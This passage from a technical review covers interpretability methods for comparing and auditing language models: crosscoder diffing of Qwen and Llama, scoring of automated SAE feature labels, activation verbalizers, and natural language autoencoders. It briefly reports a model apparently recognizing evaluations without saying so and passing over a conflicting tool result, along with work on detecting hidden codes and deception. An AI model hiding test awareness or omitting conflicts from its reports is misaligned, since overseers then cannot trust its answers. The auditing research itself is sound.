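| China's "debt trap" lending (Qwen) | 3 | not found |
| Hong Kong's status (Qwen) | 2 | not found |
| Taiwan's status (Qwen) | 2 | not found |
| Origins of COVID-19 (Qwen) | 1 | not found |

These counts depend on a loose standard for treating features as the same. In one run, the label for the CCP feature covers authoritarian governments and communist regimes in general. Jiralerspong and Bricken report no repeat runs for the copyright and ChatGPT features.

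The standard crosscoder's version of the CCP feature ranked only 1,898th by exclusivity, so a researcher who checked the top thousand would have missed it. The standard and dedicated designs both explained 0.817 of the variance and had equally accurate labels, so neither score showed that the standard design's list was missing most of the political features.

### Most exclusive features explain nothing

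Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the features they identified as exclusive do not capture a meaningful difference in behavior. A random sample of features with the maximum exclusivity score includes ones for hiking trails, leap years, winter weather and the Django web framework, which are topics that both models very likely know about.

In the 5% run, the exclusive parts contained 5,129 active, interpretable features for Qwen and 4,133 for Llama. These were too many to read, so the researchers had Claude flag those whose labels suggested a safety or political concern. Claude flagged 602, or 6.5%. This filter would have missed any feature for a harmful behavior whose label sounded harmless.

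Most of the flagged features concerned violence, hacking, sexual content and similar topics, and many had a close equivalent in the other model's exclusive part. For example, both lists had features for attempts to bypass an AI's safety rules, and the two models refused such requests in similar ways. This looks like the splitting that Minder and colleagues described. The dedicated design may encourage it, because it reserves 6,553 places for each model whether or not the models differ in that many ways. The test with $\beta$ could not easily settle this, because it compares one direction with both models' activations, which makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned copy but not for two models with unrelated axes.

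The lack of common axes also complicates the other recent comparison of separately trained models. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small models on the same text, an ordinary dense network and a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. A standard crosscoder classed many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the standard method overestimates what the models share.

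I would not put much weight on the cosines, since two models trained from scratch could represent the same concept along unrelated directions. After the researchers adjusted the crosscoder, it assigned 910 features to the mixture of experts, 3,226 to the dense model and 18,940 to both. But the features did not fall into three distinct groups, so the counts depend on where the researchers set the cutoffs, which is more of a problem for the method than the cosines are.

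Comparisons across architectures probably also miss real differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken's procedure for aligning two models' tokens skips special tokens, including the chat markers. In Gemma, 40% of the chat-only features that Minder and colleagues found were active mainly on those markers. If other chat models are similar, the aligned data leaves out the tokens where many effects of chat training are easiest to see.

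### A missing direction is not a missing concept

Jiralerspong and Bricken limit their claim to representations. Qwen has a direction for CCP alignment that has no direct linear equivalent in Llama. Llama may still represent the same idea through several features at once, or compute it in some other way, and the researchers give this same explanation for the two models' similar refusals.

In one of their own checks, the researchers started with a direction for sycophancy in Llama that they had found without using the crosscoder. None of the crosscoder's features had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with it, so the crosscoder had no single feature for sycophancy. The researchers then averaged the Qwen directions of the ten closest shared features and steered Qwen with the result. In the published example, Qwen flattered the user much as Llama had, so a combination of shared features was enough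 to transfer the concept from one model to the other.

The labels of those ten features would not have helped anyone recognize it. They include narcissistic personalities, sarcasm, blog-style writing, business correspondence and marketing, and none mentions flattery or excessive agreement.

When one model describes another from its text, a feature found only in the subject model is only weak evidence that the reader lacks a concept it needs. To read Qwen's answer about Tiananmen Square, Llama needs some way to represent the answer as evasive or favorable to the government, but it doesn't need Qwen's direction for producing such answers. The features Llama uses for this may play no part in what it would write itself. As a judge, Claude was able to rate the steered answers from their text alone, although its instructions described what to look for.

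Activation reading is more vulnerable when only one model has a feature. A linear map between the models has no single matching direction for that feature's activation, so the information may be lost or mistaken for something else.

A more direct test for text reading would be to give Llama a mixture of Qwen's ordinary and steered answers and train a simple classifier on Llama's activations to tell them apart. If the classifier succeeded, Llama's activations would contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of answer, regardless of which features the crosscoder had classed as exclusive to one model. Researchers could then check whether any of Llama's labelled features captured the difference. Jiralerspong and Bricken did not try this.

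A reader may also misdescribe a feature that it shares with the subject model. In the comparison of Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, a few thousand shared features had directions that were barely correlated between the two models, or even opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. A reader with such a feature could name the concept correctly and still misjudge how the subject model uses it.

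Lindsey and colleagues also made a preliminary comparison of three models of different sizes, training a single crosscoder on ten layers from each. They grouped the layers by which features had long directions in them. The early layers of all three models formed one group and the late layers another. The smallest model's middle layers were grouped separately from those of the two larger models, which suggests that new representations appear in the middle layers as models grow. The researchers had not yet examined the features responsible, so it is unclear whether they stand for concepts that the smallest model lacks or ones that it represents differently.

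## Tests of the labels that models write for features

Readers of a feature list depend on labels that a language model wrote. Some labels are missing, as in Llama's SAE, and others are misleading, like the one for GPT-OSS-20B's ChatGPT identity feature. Researchers can test labels in several ways, but most of these use another language model, which has its own limited set of concepts.

### How researchers make and score a label

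In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 read text that strongly activated a neuron and wrote down what the examples seemed to have in common. A model without access to the neuron's activity then used the label to predict how active the neuron would be on each token. The label's simulation score is the correlation between these predictions and the real values. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels that scored 0.8 or higher.

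Low scores are unsurprising for neurons, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Huang and colleagues (2023) tested neuron labels for precision and recall, and also changed the neurons' activity to see whether the labels predicted the effect. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, this work showed that the existing scores were a poor guide to the effects of changing a neuron's activity.

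Paulo and colleagues applied the method to SAE features. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through the subject model and its SAE. For each feature, they then showed 40 passages that activated it to Llama 3.1 70B, with the active tokens marked. Other pipelines, such as Jiang and colleagues', also include passages that don't activate the feature, for contrast.

They argue that a good label should let someone predict whether a passage activates the feature. In detection scoring, a model reads the label and some new passages and picks the ones it expects to activate the feature. In fuzzing, the passages have marked tokens, and the model decides whether those are the tokens that activate the feature. Both methods cost far less to run than simulation. On 81 labels that people had also rated, fuzzing agreed best with the human ratings (rank correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and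 detection (0.59).

The same label can score well on one test and poorly on another. One feature, active mostly on the word "is", had a label about verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, where guessing gives 0.5. It identified the right words but was almost no help in predicting which sentences containing them would activate the feature.

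Steering allows a test of a different kind. The subject model continues a prompt with and without the feature's direction added, and a scoring model estimates how probable the label is as a description of each continuation:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{steered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

A positive score means that steering pushed the text toward the label. Strong steering can make almost any feature's effect easy to recognize, so the researchers compare features only when steering changes the model's predictions by the same overall amount.

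### A label with high precision and low recall

One feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B responds to buffers, to "buffs" (enthusiasts), and to the television character Buffy. When Llama was given only the passages that activated the feature most, it wrote a label about buffers as things that separate or protect. When it was given passages from the feature's whole activation range, its label covered the other uses too. Detection accuracy was 0.74 for the narrow label and 0.93 for the broad one.

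Paulo and colleagues score labels on 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 that do not. The counts below are invented to match the two accuracies.

| Label | Active passages that fit (of 100) | Inactive passages that fit (of 100) | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffers only | 50 | 2 | 74% | 96% | 50% |
| Buffers, buffs and Buffy | 90 | 4 | 93% | 96% | 90% |

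Precision is the share of passages fitting the label that activate the feature, which is 50/52 for the narrow label. Recall is the share of activating passages that fit the label, which is 50/100 for the same label.

A reader model outputs a feature's label whenever the feature is active, so if the label has 50% recall, the description is wrong for half of the passages that activate the feature. If the label has low precision, the subject's text often fits the label while the feature is inactive, and the description leaves out a property that the text has.

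The 96% precision also greatly overstates how well the narrow label would do on ordinary text, because half of the test passages activate the feature, while most SAE features are active on less than 0.1% of ordinary text. If this feature is active in one passage in 1,000, then among 100,000 passages the label would fit 50 of the 100 active ones and 1,998 (2%) of the other 99,900. Its precision would then be 50/2,048, or about 2.4%.

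Choosing passages from the whole range gave slightly better labels on average, but it didn't help with every feature. Another feature responded most strongly to descriptions of food and leftovers, and the label based on its top passages scored 0.89 on detection. Given passages from the whole range, Llama missed the pattern and wrote a vague label about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

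### Good features with bad labels

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) split label quality into four scores in *FADE* to show what has gone wrong when a label doesn't match its feature. They computed the scores for 1,000 features at a time, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

For the first score, clarity, the judge writes new passages that fit the label, and the researchers compare the feature's strength on those with its strength on ordinary passages. If $P$ is the probability that the feature is stronger on a passage written to fit, clarity is $|2P - 1|$. A feature that is stronger on the written passage in 95% of pairs scores 0.9. Responsiveness uses the same formula, but compares natural passages that the judge has sorted into ones that fit the label and ones that don't. Purity measures whether the natural passages on which the feature is strongest all fit the label.

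The last score, faithfulness, measures what happens under steering. If $R_0$ is the share of outputs that fit the label with the feature switched off, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share that any steering strength produces, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

Raising the share from 10% to 28% would score 0.2. The average for SAE features was about 0.17, so most labels predict little about how their features affect the output.

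One feature, labelled "belt", was active on the phrase "under someone's belt". The natural passages that activated it contained the word "belt", so its responsiveness and purity were high. But passages written about belts did not activate it, so its clarity was low. A more specific label would have fixed this. Another feature, labelled "each", responded to that word and to many unrelated ones. Its clarity and purity were low, and no short label would have done much better.

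Puri and colleagues also varied one part of the procedure at a time:

| What changed | Clarity | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling model, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.35 → 0.73 |
| Labelling model, from Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-4o | 0.54 → 0.61 | 0.70 → 0.73 |
| Activating passages shown, from 5 to 50 | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| Worked examples of labelling in the prompt, from 0 to 20 | 0.53 → 0.61 | 0.70 → 0.73 |
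| Features in the SAE, from about 16,000 to 65,000 | 0.57 → 0.46 | 0.69 → 0.66 |

A very small labelling model does badly, but above that size, larger models bring only modest gains. Simulation scores were a poor substitute for the four measures. In a set of labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the 10% with the highest simulation scores were only marginally better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity.

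The judge also makes mistakes. When GPT-4o rated a passage as clearly fitting a label, GPT-4o mini agreed 79% of the time. When GPT-4o rated the fit as partial, GPT-4o mini agreed 45% of the time, although the scores leave out passages that the judge rates as partial.

The drop in clarity for the larger SAE seems to contradict Paulo and colleagues, whose labels scored higher on a larger SAE (median detection 0.74 with 131,000 features, 0.70 with 16,000). The results probably differ because narrower features make it easier to tell activating passages from random ones, which detection tests, but harder to write a label specific enough to produce text that activates the feature, which clarity requires.

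### Splitting and absorption

Features become narrower in larger SAEs partly through feature splitting. Where a small SAE has one feature for food, a larger one may have separate features for rice, bread and restaurant menus. A labelling model that reads 40 passages about rice dishes might still label the rice feature "food". That label is true of every passage that activates the feature, but it doesn't say that the feature is limited to rice. Anyone who used this feature to find mentions of food in a subject model's answers would miss mentions of bread.

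Random inactive passages seldom mention food, so detection would hardly penalize the label. EleutherAI, the research group behind this scoring software, likewise describes several common scores as biased toward recall. To correct this, it takes the inactive passages from features with similar directions, so that a label for the rice feature has to exclude text about bread. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels failed this kind of test. Ma and colleagues (2025) also tried to falsify SAE labels, and Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, cite them as finding that such labels are superficial and oversimplified.

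In feature absorption, the general feature remains but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. Suppose a model represents text about rice as the sum of a food direction and a rice direction, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the other. An SAE with one feature for each direction would need both, at a total strength of $1 + 1 = 2$. But if the rice feature points along the sum, it can rebuild the activation alone, with strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Training penalizes total strength, or the number of active features, so it favors the second solution. The food feature then stays inactive on rice, because the rice feature has absorbed the food direction.

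The label "food" still describes every passage on which the general feature is active, so the labelling model can't infer the exception from activating examples, however many it is given. The same thing could happen to a feature for unsafe advice. If the SAE also had a feature for leftover rice kept too long, the general feature might stay inactive on answers about such rice, and the specific one might have a harmless label about leftovers. A count of unsafe advice based on these labels would then miss those answers.

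### Random networks and random features

A label can also score well without showing that the model has learned anything interesting. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomized weights. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each SAE. Among the larger models, the randomized copies had fuzzing scores close to those of the trained models, but among the smallest, the trained models had a clearer advantage.

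A random network produces meaningless text, but its activations still depend on its input. The word "rice" always enters it as the same list of numbers, so a feature can detect the word. If an input is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$ with most entries of $z$ equal to zero, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions change from $D$ to $WD$, but $z$ stays the same, and an SAE can still find it. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks may also make their inputs look sparser. They do not establish which effect is responsible. When they gave each occurrence of a word a new random input, the scores fell almost to chance.

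The features themselves did differ between trained and random models. The researchers used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. A feature active on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy increased in later layers, as expected of more abstract features. In random models, it tended to stay low because most features detected one or a few tokens, which makes their labels easy to write and score.

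The result started an argument about how much to trust SAEs. A commenter in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of the result, reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accept it as valid but attribute part of it to the labelling pipeline. The commenter was not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data instead of the model. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and they cite an earlier study of chess-playing networks in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from the trained network.

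Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained network but made part of the SAE random. They first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some of them thousands of times more frequent than others. Four types of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, almost all of them the most frequent ones. Better labels can't fix this, because the SAEs never learned most of the rare features.

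Researchers trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while keeping each feature direction close to its random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Labels for these SAEs' features predicted when the features were active with an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. In another version, they fixed the encoder at random values, so chance largely determined when each feature was active. About 30% of those features still had labels that scored above 0.7.

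The 0.88 is less damaging than it looks. The encoder determines when a feature is active, and in that version it could learn freely. The constraint on directions is also looser than it sounds. If $r$ is the random starting direction and $t$ is a true feature's direction perpendicular to it, the SAE can use

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,t$$

This satisfies the constraint and still has a cosine of 0.6 with the true feature. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The "random" features could therefore learn a good deal.

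When Paulo and colleagues tested an SAE with no training at all, its median detection score was only 0.54, close to the 0.51 for labels assigned at random. So the usual scores can separate a trained SAE from an untrained one, but they are less reliable for SAEs in between. Small differences in score may also be noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin's audit of the standard evaluation suite for SAEs, found that two measures were unfit for use and that the others varied more between repeated runs than researchers had assumed. Korznikov and colleagues describe their own results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

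### What a feature does when it is active

All of these labels describe the text that activates a feature, but some features are easier to describe by their effects. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words associated with reputation. It is active where such a word is likely to come next, and those passages have little else in common, so the label based on them scored only 0.6 on detection. Features with worse fuzzing scores were slightly more likely to have better steering scores.

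This matters when one model reads another's text. If a feature like this is active in the reader, the reader was predicting a word about reputation, even if the subject model didn't write one. A label about reputation would present that prediction as a property of the answer.

Liu and Deng work out a feature's role from the model's weights, without example text or a labelling model. They multiply the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns activations into next-token predictions, which gives every token a score for how much the feature promotes it. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, the highest-scoring tokens were "trusted", "distrust", "mistrust" and other forms of "trust". A similar calculation with the encoder shows which input tokens tend to activate the feature.

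The researchers counted a feature as semantic if its top tokens had similar spellings and similar representations in the model, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. About 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed all three tests. These shares depend heavily on the cutoffs. They set each cutoff at the median for one chosen layer, so half of that layer's features pass each test. The remaining features may also be meaningful, since a property such as flattery or evasiveness need not favor any particular cluster of words.

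The evidence that the method identifies real effects is stronger. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing a semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable non-semantic feature did. Other features influenced attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses. Removing a feature that directs a token's attention changed that attention by a median of at least 43 times as much as removing a matched feature did.

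A feature that mainly steers attention may have no topic, but the standard pipeline still prompts a language model to name one. The label may fairly summarize some passages yet miss the feature's function entirely.

### Finding the cause of a bad label

A label can score low because the feature is poor, because the labelling model was given too few examples or the wrong ones, or because the model had no suitable concept for what it was shown. Researchers can tell these causes apart by changing one while holding the other two constant.

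The example passages are the easiest part to change. For the buffer feature, choosing different passages raised the score from 0.74 to 0.93 with the same labelling model. Showing more passages made less difference. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, the median detection score rose from 0.71 with 10 passages to 0.74 with 40, then stopped improving. Passages that almost activate the feature would probably help more with splitting and absorption, because they show the limits of what activates it.

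To test for a missing concept, researchers can change the labelling model while keeping the feature and the passages the same. Median detection scores were 0.70 for labels by Llama 8B, 0.74 for Llama 70B, 0.75 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 0.74 for labels that people wrote for 100 features. This plateau suggests that missing concepts are not the main problem for typical features. But the features came from Gemma 2 9B, which is smaller than the best labelling models and was trained on similar text, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the labelling model is older or weaker than the model it describes.

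Even the improvement from small to large labelling models may not come from extra concepts. Llama 3.2 1B often failed to keep to the requested answer format, which would lower its scores whatever concepts it had. Feldhus and Kopf also ask, as a question for future research, whether labelling models favor simple descriptions, such as names of cities, and miss abstract or relational ones, such as subject-verb agreement.

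If every model fails to label a feature well, the feature may be poor, or it may follow a regular pattern that none of the models can describe. A simple classifier could help to separate these cases. It would be trained on another model's activations to predict which passages activate the feature. If it did well where every label did badly, the feature would have a consistent pattern that the labels missed. If the classifier also failed, that would be weaker evidence that the feature is poor, because the other model might not represent the pattern. None of the studies above ran this test.

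A researcher who suspected that the labelling model lacked a concept could define it in the model's prompt and ask for a new label. The scoring model would need the same definition, because without it a correct label in unfamiliar terms could score as badly as a wrong one.

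## Experiments on translating one model's activations into another's words

A labelling model infers what a feature means from passages that activate it. A verbalizer gets the activation itself, so it might report things that no passage shows, such as a fact the subject model has recalled. But a verbalizer is also a language model with its own knowledge, so a correct fact in its description may have come from either model.

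### Whether the verbalizer needs the activation

Li and colleagues examined two methods. Patchscopes needs no training when the reader and the subject are the same model. It takes the activation of the subject's last token, puts it in place of a token in a prompt such as "The official currency of x", and has the reader continue the text. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the reader on questions and answers about activations, and gives it one layer's activations for every token of the input.

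Earlier papers had evaluated these methods with questions such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. Li and colleagues put the same questions to an ordinary copy of the reader, which was given the subject's input text but no activations. Averaged over six kinds of question, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 from the text alone, compared with 0.64 using LIT and 0.38 using Patchscopes. Mistral's Ministral 8B scored 0.68 from the text alone, higher than with LIT (0.61) or Patchscopes (0.27). High scores on these questions are therefore no evidence that a verbalizer gets anything from an activation that it couldn't get from the input text.

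The researchers then trained an inverter, a model that reconstructs the input text from Llama's activations. With the activations of every token, it recovered the text almost word for word. With only the last token's activation, it kept the sentence structure but changed the names. For example, a phrase about moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005 became one about the Emirates Stadium. An ordinary Llama given only the text reconstructed from all the activations answered the currency questions with 0.82 accuracy, compared with 0.79 for LIT. It matched or beat LIT on four of the six kinds of question and did worse on the two about athletes. LIT may work largely by recovering the text and answering from that.

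### PersonaQA

To separate what the two models knew, Li and colleagues taught the subject model facts that the reader model could not know. Their dataset, PersonaQA, describes 72 imaginary people, each with a country and a favorite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Claude and GPT-4o wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and the researchers fine-tuned the subject model on these texts.

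The dataset has three versions. In the original, the details fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket. The shuffled version reassigns the details, so Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. The third version, PersonaQA-Fantasy, uses made-up words for both names and details. For example, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

During the test, the subject processed only a sentence such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz". The reader received the resulting activations and had to complete a phrase such as "The country of origin for x". With LIT, Llama's accuracy on countries was 0.72 for the original version, 0.03 for the shuffled one and 0.00 for the invented one. Both methods scored 0.00 on all six attributes of the invented people. The subject had learned these facts, since its accuracy ranged from 0.50 on board games to 0.92 on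 music when the researchers prompted it directly.

Li and colleagues also took the LIT answers about the subject trained on shuffled facts and scored them against both sets of details.

| Attribute | Agreement with what the subject had learned | Agreement with the original details |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Food | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Drink | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Music | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Sport | 0.08 | 0.36 |
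| Board game | 0.01 | 0.42 |

The subject had never seen the original details in its fine-tuning. The reader apparently recovered the name from the activations and answered with whatever it associated with that name, so it described a model that had learned "France" as if it had learned "Pakistan". Patchscopes did somewhat better on the shuffled facts, scoring 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games. But it gets credit if any of the reader's 32 layers produces the correct answer, and an ordinary Llama given 32 attempts and no activations scored 0.19 on both.

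In the reverse test, the reader had learned about an invented world and the subject had not. A reader that reported only the subject's knowledge would have scored zero. With LIT, the scores ranged from 0.12 on countries to 0.45 on food. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so a reader choosing among them at random would score about 0.10. The result for countries may therefore be no better than chance, but the result for food is much harder to attribute to luck. Even the lucky guesses used invented words that can only have come from the reader, because the subject had never encountered them.

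### What the zero does and doesn't show

The score of zero on the invented version is weaker evidence against verbalizers than it seems, because the reader had to spell out words it had never seen, such as "Zephyrball", from the activation. The shuffled version is a fairer test because its answers are words the reader knows, such as "France" and "skiing", and the reader still failed.

It is also unclear how much of the knowledge was in the activations. The subject's correct answers show that its weights stored the facts. But "My name is Gravos Brixuna" contains no question about a country, so the subject may not have retrieved one by the layer that the researchers recorded. To check, they trained a simple classifier on the activations for 160 people from a larger invented set and tested it on 40 others. It picked the right answer from at most ten options between 18% and 38% of the time. That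 is better than chance but poor, although 160 examples is very few for activations with 4,096 numbers.

A later method did recover such facts. Activation oracles, like the readers in LIT, learn to answer questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained oracles on an original model's activations, then applied them without further training to copies fine-tuned on the biographies of 100 fictional people. Given the same "My name is" prompt, the oracles extracted facts that only the fine-tuned copies had learned, though success varied between models. So the facts can be present in the activations, and a verbalizer can report them without having learned them itself. However, an oracle is very similar to a fine-tuned copy of its own base model, so the result doesn't show that a reader could do this for an unrelated model.

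*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles develop blind spots for particular concepts. The paper distinguishes between information that an activation represents and information that the oracle can put into the intended answer. So the subject model may still represent a concept that the oracle doesn't mention.

The wording of the question can also change the answer. Li and colleagues gave a LIT reader the activations for a phrase about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin. It gave the New Zealand dollar as the official currency but the fifty-cent coin as the national currency. When they asserted in the question that the currency must be the shekel, the reader's output agreed. An auditor who asks whether a model is being deceptive may likewise get a "yes" because of how the question is worded.

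### Reading an unrelated model

In the experiments so far, the reader and the subject were versions of the same model. Li and colleagues also trained Ministral to read Llama's activations. Accuracy on the questions about countries' currencies fell from 0.79, when Llama read Llama, to 0.00. The best of the six results was 0.20, for athletes' sports, compared with 0.84 within Llama. Ministral answered 85% of the currency questions correctly from the text, so it had most of the knowledge it needed, and the information was lost somewhere between the two models.

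Many of the wrong answers were fluent. For a phrase about paella in the Balearic Islands, Ministral named Japan as the country of origin. For a phrase about a battalion in Vietnam, it described a new species of butterfly from Australia. It often got the topic right on questions like those in its training. When the correct answer was that an assistant would express itself visually, with metaphors from art and design, Ministral described a creative and artistic manner that focused on the beauty of patterns. The researchers acknowledge that inadequate training on their part may explain the failures.

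Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) make a broader comparison in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. Their privileged access hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained on the same task. They fine-tuned several reader models to take the direction of an SAE feature from Llama 3.1 8B and write the feature's public label. A judge compared the readers' labels with the public ones for 1,550 features left out of training.

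The researchers also gave the readers whole activations and differences between pairs of activations, neither of which had appeared in training. They scored each description of these inputs by how well it predicted activity along the input's direction on real text. All scores are out of 100.

| Reader of Llama 3.1 8B | Held-out features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
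| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random starting map | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained map | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| No reader: label of the nearest training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

Llama itself and its two close relatives did best. Qwen was only six points behind on features. But on whole activations, which an audit would mostly involve, it scored less than half as much as Llama and well below the crude method of copying the label of the most similar training feature. Qwen had learned to label the kind of input it trained on, but not to interpret Llama's activations more generally.

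Llama 3.1 70B is far more capable than the 8B model, yet it was worse than that model at describing its activations. The 70B model's own activations have twice as many numbers, so a map must first convert the smaller model's activations. Li, Guo and colleagues tried starting this map from random numbers and from a version fitted beforehand on ordinary text, which brought the converted activations close to the 70B model's own. Compared with the random start, the fitted one raised the score on features by about ten points and nearly tripled the score on whole activations. The researchers also found that readers tended to score higher when their activations were more similar to the subject's.

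The term "privileged access" overstates a model's advantage in describing itself, much of which seems to come from having activations in the right format. A second experiment, with Gemma 2 9B as the subject, supports this less clearly. Gemma's chat version scored 57, Gemma itself 43, and Llama 3.1 8B 34, barely above the 32 for copying the nearest label. The chat version's 14-point lead over the model itself suggests that similarity is not all that matters.

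Errors in the public labels affect all these scores. In a sample of 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero, the researchers attributed about 28% of the scores to clear mistakes by the reader and 43.5% to ambiguous or wrong public labels.

Some of the advantage over an outside reader appears even when there are no activations to translate. In another task, Qwen3 8B answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint such as "Hint: A". Readers had to predict, from the text alone, whether removing the hint would change Qwen's answer and what the new answer would be. After training, Qwen was exactly right 83% of the time and Llama 58%. A copy of Qwen presumably starts with a good idea of how Qwen would answer, while Llama has to learn this from examples.

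### Natural language autoencoders

All of these readers learned from questions with known answers or from existing labels, so their training covered only what someone had already described. The natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic published in May 2026, does most of its learning without such answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, started both of its networks as copies of the subject model. For an activation $h$, a verbalizer $V$ that writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens, and a reconstructor $R$ that rebuilds the activation from it, training minimizes

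$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\Big[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\Big]$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and activations as targets. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with smaller reconstruction error more likely. After the initial training on Claude's summaries, the fraction of variance explained was typically 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6 to 0.8.

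The loss doesn't require descriptions to be true, or even readable, so the two networks could in principle develop a private code. To look for one, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The variance explained dropped only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and in one transcript even before the word "vodka", the prompt's only plausible cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. Because the data could be checked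 independently, this case is some of the best evidence that such descriptions can be informative.

In another transcript, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate analysis of SAE features supported this.

In the audit, the researchers also looked for signs that the model recognized tests without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the descriptions referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of transcripts met this standard on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its answers. In real coding sessions the rate was 4% (two of 50), and both sessions were about designing evaluations. Nobody can check directly what the model believed,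 so the researchers rewrote the test prompts to be more realistic. The rate then fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations they tried.

### False details and true themes

The descriptions also contain many false statements, which the researchers call confabulations. For example, the verbalizer described a text about Korean historical records as citing the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about a text's theme were more often correct than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. The researchers therefore read descriptions for repeated themes and distrust individual details.

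A small invented example shows how a false detail can survive training. Suppose an activation is $(0.96, 0.28)$, where the first number stands for Korean court history and the second for a particular chronicle. From a vague description, the reconstructor produces $(0.70, 0)$, with a squared error of

$$0.26^2 + 0.28^2 \approx 0.146$$

Naming the wrong chronicle makes the theme unmistakable, and the reconstructor now produces $(0.96, -0.05)$. The error falls to $0.33^2 \approx 0.109$, so the false description gets a higher reward. The right name would get an even higher one, but the verbalizer may not be able to recover it. In the real system, deleting false claims related to the text hurt the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, as we would expect from the example. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, which suggests that reinforcement learning didn't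 cause them and did little to remove them.

False claims about the text are easy to catch by checking the text. There is no comparable way to check claims about the model's internal reasoning, and their error rate is unknown.

### A test with a hidden motive

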